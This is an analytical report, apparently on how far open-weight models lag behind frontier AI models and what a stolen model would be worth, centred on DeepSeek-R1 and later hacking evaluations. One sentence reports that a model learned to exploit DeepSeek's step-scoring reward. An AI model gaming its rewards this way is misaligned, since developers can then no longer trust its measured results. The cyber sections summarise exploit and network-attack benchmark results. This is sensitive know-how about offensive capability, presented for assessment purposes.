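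Catch-up times since then have mostly been shorter. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview by about four months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average open-weight lag at around three months in October 2025. Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open-weight developers needed to catch up with the first leading model has halved with each new generation of AI. But the decline may not be steady. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

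In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models since 2023, the lag peaked at 14 months with GPT-4, twice the average and well above the minimum of four months. Epoch AI recalculates the lag for every day, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. The lag therefore grew by a day each day that no Chinese model matched GPT-4, reaching 14 months in May 2024. There were still some long waits after that. In December 2025, Chinese developers had still not passed OpenAI's o3, which had come out eight months earlier.

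GPT-4 held its long lead when very few developers could train at its scale. In November 2023, Falcon's developers still described open models trained with more than 10,000 petaflop-days as rare, and GPT-4 had used about 24 times that much compute. Its sixteen-month lead would therefore be a poor default estimate for a model stolen today, unless that model's developer had a similar lead in compute and followers had no cheaper way to reach the same level.

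## How did DeepSeek-R1 match o1 within about four months?

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Rivals had taken nine to 16 months to match GPT-4, largely because they couldn't train at its scale. Turning an existing language model into a reasoning model took much less compute. By December 2024 DeepSeek had a language model strong enough to start from. Months before o1 came out, it had also published the algorithm it would use to train R1.

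### The dates and the scores

| Date | Event | Days before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and publishes scores for the full o1 | 130 |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of R1 | about 60 |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI's dated version of the full o1, the one DeepSeek used for comparison | 34 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and its weights | 0 |

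Lockwood, in *DeepSeek R1*, points out that R1 came only a month after the version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. That month understates how long DeepSeek took to catch up, because OpenAI already had most of o1's ability in September. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1-preview, also gives scores for the full o1 model. The scores below for R1 and the December version of o1 come from DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

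| Benchmark | o1-preview | o1, September | o1, December | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 85.5 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1258 | 1673 | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | – | – | 48.9 | 49.2 |
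| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | – | – | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | – | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 was far ahead of o1-preview in mathematics and programming contests, but slightly behind it on GPQA Diamond. R1 roughly matched the December o1 in mathematics, programming contests and software repair, but was well behind it on factual questions.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* counts 11 results that DeepSeek reports for both models, with o1 ahead on six. Two of those six are the rating and percentile from the same Codeforces contests, so if they are counted once, each model leads on five. Epoch AI still expects o1 to be a little better overall, because developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to use from mainland China, so the two models may have been tested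 under different settings.

Test questions leaking into R1's training data can't explain much of the match. On the 2025 AIME, a 15-problem exam held after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, a difference of less than one problem.

For competition mathematics, a theft would have saved DeepSeek very little time. If it had needed a month to set up a stolen copy, stealing o1-preview on its release day would have saved at most 100 days, and stealing the December version on 17 December would have saved four.

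### What OpenAI revealed and what it kept secret

Rivals learned from OpenAI's September announcement that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good results, could teach a language model to reason at length. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME. In one, accuracy rose steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and in the other it rose with the time the model spent thinking about each question. A rival could conclude that putting more compute into this approach would keep improving results, at least over the range in the charts.

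OpenAI also said the model had learned to detect its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. It published several full examples of o1-preview's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's algorithm, the problems used in training, how it calculated rewards or how much compute it used. Ordinary users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full reasoning, including "competitive advantage" and wanting to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. The commercial reason was a good one, because DeepSeek later found that fine-tuning on a fairly small set of reasoning examples could turn a base model into a capable reasoner. Epoch AI thinks this explains why a lab would want to keep such examples secret.

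DeepSeek therefore had to find a method that worked, and it reports several failed attempts. It tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but steps are hard to define and check, and the model learned to exploit the system that scored them. It tried tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Reinforcement learning, which eventually worked, failed at first on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, where answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. DeepSeek saw large gains only when it moved to models of 32 billion parameters and above.

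A developer has more reason to continue after failures like these if it knows that a method has worked elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab makes a breakthrough and others try to repeat it because they now know it is possible.

Several other developers released reasoning models within months of o1. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, Google released an experimental reasoning version of Gemini in December, and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 in January 2025. Kimi k1.5 also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*. In DeepSeek's comparison, QwQ scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 90.6% on MATH, both above o1-preview, but only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond. In competition mathematics alone, open-weight models therefore trailed o1-preview by less than three months.

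It is unclear how much OpenAI's announcement sped up DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek had already used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in early 2024, so it might have developed something like R1 without the hint, but later.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained model behind V3. It has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

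The next step produced an intermediate model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave the base model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic with answers that a computer could check. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek neither showed it how to reason nor graded its working. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Code counted as correct if it passed a set of tests. The model earned a separate reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

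DeepSeek then scored each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

*advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. Ignoring the format reward, the formula gives these values for a group of 16:

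| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.9 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.7 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.7 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, because every attempt gets the same reward. The base model matters so much partly because it has to solve some problems by luck before reinforcement learning can improve it. Epoch AI considers getting a good, cheap and fast base model to be most of the difficulty in building something like R1.

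GRPO also saves compute. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. To keep training stable, it limits how much a single update can make any attempt more likely, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

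R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training updates. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning the model developed for itself. But they also note that the base model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, with many worked solutions. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened habits the model had already picked up from people.

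R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese and was poor at general writing, so DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four further stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable reasoning examples. These began as correct R1-Zero answers, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a more natural style.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
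3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The later stages added only two percentage points on AIME 2024. They helped far more with programming contests, where the rating went from 1444 to 2029, and with ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, where the score went from 53.6 to 92.3. On GPQA Diamond the score fell from 75.8 for R1-Zero to 71.5 for R1. R1-Zero had therefore already matched the December o1 in graduate-level science, and DeepSeek gave up some of that for a model people would want to use. (DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller open models on R1's examples.)

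Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and training R1 took about 80 more, so the final runs took less than 12 days in total. DeepSeek must have spent most of the 130 days finding the method, preparing data and waiting for V3.

### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, meaning DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a memo on 12 February 2026 that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid their origin. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek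 employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

Some American commentators treat the matter as settled. Yusuf Mahmood testified to the same committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had carried out a "distillation attack" to create R1, and he cited DeepSeek's paper as describing the company's use of external data.

In the paper, DeepSeek acknowledges only that V3-Base may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. It says that the pre-training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not deliberately add such material in the last phase of pre-training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also told the referees for *Nature*, which published a revised version of the paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying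 reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

Some evidence supports DeepSeek's claim that R1 did not learn its reasoning from OpenAI's examples. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have collected it in bulk through the normal service, although final answers and summaries were available. Other labs have also tried the published recipe. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the *Nature* referees, told Scientific American that their results suggest it works well enough without OpenAI's examples, but he added that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had not used them.

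The third is an experiment that DeepSeek ran on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before anyone could have copied o1. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On AIME 2025 it solved 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's version. These scores are far below R1's 79.8%. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without help from o1, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek had help with R1.

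DeepSeek's denial is also limited to reasoning examples. The 200,000 other examples in R1's fine-tuning set came partly from the set DeepSeek had used for V3, and the origins of that earlier set are less clear. DeepSeek has not published its training data, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. OpenAI's memo, as Bloomberg reported it, describes suspicious access to OpenAI's models but does not trace any of the outputs into R1.

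DeepSeek probably didn't need OpenAI's outputs to get R1's reasoning ability. It may have used some anyway, but only its training records or OpenAI's detailed logs could settle that. The answer matters less to the value of a theft than people arguing about it in Washington suggest, because anything DeepSeek got by querying OpenAI's models, even without permission, is part of the baseline against which that value is measured.

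### What R1 cost

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little compute, neither of which OpenAI has confirmed.

R1's compute figure is firmer because most of it comes from pre-training V3-Base. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In early 2025 Epoch AI added about 6 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning, assuming that DeepSeek used 65,536 attempts per update. DeepSeek later gave the number as 512, so the reinforcement learning must have taken much less compute than Epoch AI estimated, though this hardly changes the total.

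The money follows the same pattern. These are the costs of the final training runs, pricing each H800 at $2 an hour:

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pre-training V3-Base (Epoch AI's estimate) | about $5.3 million |
| Training R1-Zero | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | $82,000 |
| Total | about $5.6 million |

When DeepSeek published the last three figures in 2025, ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* reported that training R1 had cost $294,000 "all told". That figure excludes the base model, which cost about 18 times as much.

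DeepSeek spent more than $5.6 million to develop R1, because that figure excludes salaries, the failed attempts at tree search and step-by-step rewards, and all the smaller experiments that led to V3 and R1. Epoch AI finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If the same is true of DeepSeek, its compute alone cost more than double the total in the table.

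Another question is whether DeepSeek under-reported the compute used in the final runs. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that distillation would contradict the company's low figures. But DeepSeek would have had to process 14.8 trillion tokens whatever their source, and Epoch AI calculates that the reported chip-hours are, if anything, high for a model with V3's design.

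R1 came much sooner after o1 than Llama 3.1 405B came after GPT-4, partly because the last stage of R1's training was cheap. Meta had first needed a huge increase in training compute, whereas DeepSeek could turn V3-Base into R1 for about a twentieth of what the base model had cost. Epoch AI estimated that V3 itself was around six months behind the leading American labs, and some earlier followers' models had been at least as close to the frontier.

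### Counting from OpenAI's private work

OpenAI had o1 running before September 2024, at least a few weeks before its release. It gave a version of the model extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics at the beginning of that month. In July, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning technology code-named Strawberry, which *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) connects with o1. R1 came about six months after the Reuters report.

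The earliest public trace of o1 is from November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about an AI breakthrough. Later accounts link that work to o1. Counted from that report, DeepSeek's lag is 14 months, more than three times the 130 days between the releases.

The 14-month figure is too long to use as the lag for a stolen model, because it starts with a research result and ends with a finished product. Nobody has shown that OpenAI had anything at o1's level in November 2023. Any estimate of the lag between working models must also subtract the time DeepSeek had its own model working before release. Its November 2024 preview shows that it had some kind of reasoning model two months before R1, though it is harder to establish how good that model was compared with o1.

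A thief in late 2023 might have gained more from OpenAI's research notes than from its weights. With the notes, DeepSeek could have learned that reinforcement learning worked, up to ten months before OpenAI's announcement in September 2024. It could hardly have used all ten months, because its experiments failed on small models. DeepSeek did get good results with a 230-billion-parameter model, but that model dates from about June 2024, so the useful warning for it would have been closer to three months.

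## How far behind the frontier are followers in 2026?

DeepSeek needed about four months to match o1-preview, and four months is still a fair estimate of the lag for the best open-weight models in 2026. Recent estimates for general ability mostly fall between two and seven months, though estimates from benchmarks with private questions are eight to ten months. In hacking, the lag is about four to seven months. The leading American developers usually trail one another by less than four months.

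### The current estimates

Several groups have published estimates of the lag since October 2025. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, averaged it over 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI ability by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can complete.

| Date | Followers | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
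| October 2025 | Open-weight | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), average since January 2023 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Open-weight | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Open-weight | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| May 2026 | Open-weight | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| June 2026 | Open-weight | Average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 months | Dborin |
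| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | CAISI's tests in all subjects; level with GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | Open-weight | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |
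| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days | Raschka |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the frontier depends on when the count stops. The model is level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and published the weights on 4 November, at 64 days. No open-weight developer had released a better model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

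The lag is shortest on release day and then grows until someone in the group releases a better model. Raschka puts Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, 95 days behind when its weights came out. The weights of K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no better open-weight model had appeared in between, the lag would have grown to about 195 days before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. It would have averaged nearly five months over that period, although neither model was much more than three months behind at release.

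Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, so its four months and Raschka's 64 days are closer than they look. The daily average is the better guide to how long someone would wait for an open-weight model, because a theft can happen at any point between releases.

### Why the estimates differ

Amazon Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months on the same index. A government willing to run a Chinese model has a much shorter wait than one that will use only American models, so it has less to gain from stealing a closed model. However, when Ihle and colleagues repeated the analysis in *How far behind are open models?* with only Chinese models instead of all open-weight ones, the results hardly changed for any period after July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1.

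Even a single model's lag depends on the choice of test. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, had no lag in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in those tests.

The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that K3 trailed only those two models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Raschka dates Fable 5 to 9 June, so K3 was 37 days behind at launch and 48 days behind on 27 July, when Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The 95-day lag comes from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. It starts on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which K3 had beaten on the Intelligence Index.

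Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models were six to eight months behind. That is a reasonable reading of the Artificial Analysis scores, but K3 did much worse at hacking.

An average can also hide a single very weak result, which Lambert gives as a reason not to average test results at all. Lambert suspected in the newsletter Interconnects that the Artificial Analysis index of the time made open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they were. Lambert expected these models to stay close in coding, where training data is plentiful and a computer can check the results. Dborin found that much of the improvement in models' scores had come from coding.

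Followers can take far longer to catch up on unusual tasks. R1 matched o1-preview in competition mathematics within 130 days, but open-weight developers had still not caught up with o1 on WeirdML after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Ihle and colleagues speculate that the lag on real work, which nobody has measured, is longer still, because the big closed developers have more varied data and can use feedback from more business customers.

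Developers' own tests usually give the shortest lags. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was released only two months before GLM-5.2. But on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the older Opus 4.6 (60%) and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro (44%), which was almost two months older. It came closer to Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, where it scored 75%, only four points lower. Z.ai's claim is therefore believable for familiar coding tests but not for software work in general.

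Government testers also get access to versions of closed models that ordinary customers don't. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with system-level safeguards switched off, so that filters outside the model would not block its answers. This is the right comparison for theft, because a thief would run the stolen weights on separate hardware without those filters.

### Hacking ability

Some thieves would want a model mainly for cyberattacks, and a general index is a poor guide to how well a model can hack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its first public estimate of the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It followed this with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). The table also includes estimates from Epoch AI (Barry,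 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and Lyptus Research (described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*).

| Date | Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Releases from January to September | AISI, internal tests | – | 6–10 months |
| 2026 | Best available | Lyptus, length of hacking tasks | – | 5.7 months |
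| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber version of the ECI | – | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

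AISI's short tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering and breaking cryptography. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually need an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month lag one of the better-supported figures here.

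The simulated network is a harder test because the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI gives this result less weight than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model can also stall either because it lacks the skill to break into the next machine or because it loses track of a long task.

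The estimates are also biased against open-weight models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. Results in tests like these depend heavily on how much computing a model is allowed. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of about three hours when allowed two million tokens, and of more than ten hours when allowed ten million.

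Epoch AI's figure is longer than AISI's partly because the two count to different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open-weight model of late October, GLM-5.3, with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Their figure therefore includes the time since GLM-5.3 came out, whereas AISI counts only to the open-weight model's release. Epoch AI also published its estimate a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro.

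### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot had published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Simulated network, steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

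ExploitBench tests a model on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards points for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. In the most serious stage, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The leading American models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), while Kimi K3 did not reach it for any.

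K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's success shows only that it can attack small, badly protected systems once it has a way in.

The two institutes didn't convert these results into months, but the results give a rough minimum for K3's lag. GPT-5.5 had scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2. K3 scored lower despite coming out 12 weeks after GPT-5.5, so it was at least that far behind on this test. The comparison is loose because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the two assessments.

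By December, AISI had found K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, the closed frontier in June, on three new networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level, and AISI thinks the lag "has broadly held" since July. AISI warned in July that open-weight developers might not match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring, but Moonshot seems to have kept pace, at least on these networks.

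Moonshot could probably have made K3.1 Pro better at hacking. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed hacking data from the model before releasing it. If that weakened the model, Moonshot may be closer to the frontier in hacking than the people who download its weights.

A model several months behind the frontier can still do a lot of damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Someone who wanted only that ability would not have needed to steal a closed model.

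### Is the lag shrinking?

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 3 months, January 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, January to May 2026 | Slightly longer |
| 17 public and private benchmarks | Shortest in January 2025 | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private in May 2026 | Longer |
| 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months in June 2026 | Steady |
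| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months, V4 Pro | 6 months, GLM-5.2 | Shorter, on partly different tests |
| Progress Index, at release | 95 days, Kimi K3 | 64 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Shorter |
| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months in 2025 | 4–7 months in July 2026, about the same in December | Shorter, then steady |

The lag in general ability probably grew between early 2025 and spring 2026 and has shrunk since. The estimates that show it growing all stop in May, before Kimi K3 came out. According to Mozilla, the gap on the ECI averaged eight points in the first five months of 2026 but was five points on 1 September.

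That fall in points understates how much time Moonshot and others made up. The frontier rose about eight ECI points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, then another eight in a little over four months from GPT-5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1. At the faster pace, five points take a bit less than three months, which is close to what Raschka found. This calculation is rough because old ECI scores can shift.

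The improvement since the spring depends heavily on one developer, Moonshot. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training, as Franzen notes, so Moonshot cut its release-day lag by a month without pre-training a new model. Amazon, which began publishing at this level only in December, was still almost six months behind. Nobody has yet repeated the private-benchmark comparison with K3.1 Pro, so it is unclear whether the eight-to-ten-month figure still holds.

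Extending these trends into the future is risky. In June, Dborin fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which reached zero on 3 December 2026, but didn't take the prediction seriously because the average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the company's Progress Index.

Mozilla's data lead to a similar prediction. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, a lag of 4.4 months would disappear in about 11 months. But METR has tested few open-weight models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that METR's latest result for a Chinese model dated from November 2025. That model, a version of Kimi K2, performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, which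 suggests a lag about twice as long as Mozilla's.

The lag in hacking ability shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, at least on AISI's tests. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI's chart of the same ability shows Chinese models improving since early 2025 but always behind American ones.

### Lags among the leading closed developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic take turns in the lead, so each is often a follower. The scores behind Epoch AI's May estimate let readers calculate how long each developer's main models took to pass a rival's. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

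| Developer | Days to pass GPT-5 | Days to pass Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | 23 |
| Google | 103 | – |
| Anthropic | 182 | 79 |
| Meta | 244 | 141 |
| Moonshot (open-weight) | 256 | not by 28 May 2026 |

The 182-day estimate of Anthropic's lag is probably too high. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and scored 149.9, 0.1 points lower, and both scores are uncertain by several points. If we count the two models as equal, Anthropic's lag falls to three and a half months, about the same as Google's. The index may also understate how well Claude models repair software.

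At GPT-5's level, Meta's lag was hardly shorter than Moonshot's, although Meta is a far larger company with a closed model. But Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, scored 155.1, well above GPT-5. The frontier had first reached that score only 62 days earlier, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day. Meta therefore reached GPT-5's level eight months late, but the same model put it only two months behind at the higher level.

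The leaders were still close together in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart describe this as the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Google had taken at most 52 days to match Fable 5.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in the same month, and it also matched Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Franzen reports that it scored above GPT-6 Astra on the same company's Intelligence Index. Some leading closed developers may therefore be no further ahead of the best open-weight developer than they are of each other, at least on the tests in these indexes.

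A stolen model takes a month to set up, so OpenAI would have gained nothing by stealing Gemini 3 Pro on its release day, because its own GPT-5.2 came out 23 days later. Meta, however, would have saved seven months by stealing GPT-5.

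## Does matching an older model close the gap to the newest one?

In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. A week earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. As yaroslavvb notes, 3.4 months is the gap at GPT-5.4's level, and the newest closed model was further ahead. Someone deciding in June whether Fable 5 was worth stealing needed to know how long open-weight developers would take to reach 60.

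### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the level of the follower's current best model. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the current frontier. The L in the formula for time saved is forward-looking, because it runs from the leader's release until the follower matches it, which may not have happened yet. Nearly all published estimates are of the backward-looking lag.

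One pair of models can give both the forward-looking and the backward-looking lag. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. That was the forward-looking lag in September 2024, though nobody could have measured it then, and the backward-looking lag in January 2025.

Estimating the forward-looking lag from recent closed models that followers have already matched makes it look too short, because those are the ones they matched quickly. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, Kimi K3 had passed GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model from February, after 161 days. No open-weight model had passed GPT-5.4 Pro, which had been out for 180 days. An average of completed matches would leave out the longer lag for GPT-5.4 Pro. *How far behind are open models?* avoids this bias by assigning each lag to the date of the follower's release, but it measures only the backward-looking lag.

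The two lags are equal if the leader and follower improve at the same steady pace. If their steady paces differ, the backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the leader's pace, and the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the follower's pace. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's publicly released models gain 18.1 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Moonshot's gain 13.8. At those rates, an eight-point gap is a backward-looking lag of 5.3 months and a forward-looking lag of 7.0 months.

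### A stolen model stands still

Suppose the frontier rises by r points a month and a rival follows the same path L months later. On the day the newest model comes out, at level F, the rival is at F − rL. It steals the model and can run it at once. The stolen model stays at F, while the models the rival would have built anyway gain r points a month. After t months:

*advantage = F − (F − rL + rt) = r(L − t)*

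The advantage starts at rL points and is gone after L months. On a graph it forms a triangle with height rL and base L, so its area is:

*total advantage = ½ × L × rL = rL²/2*

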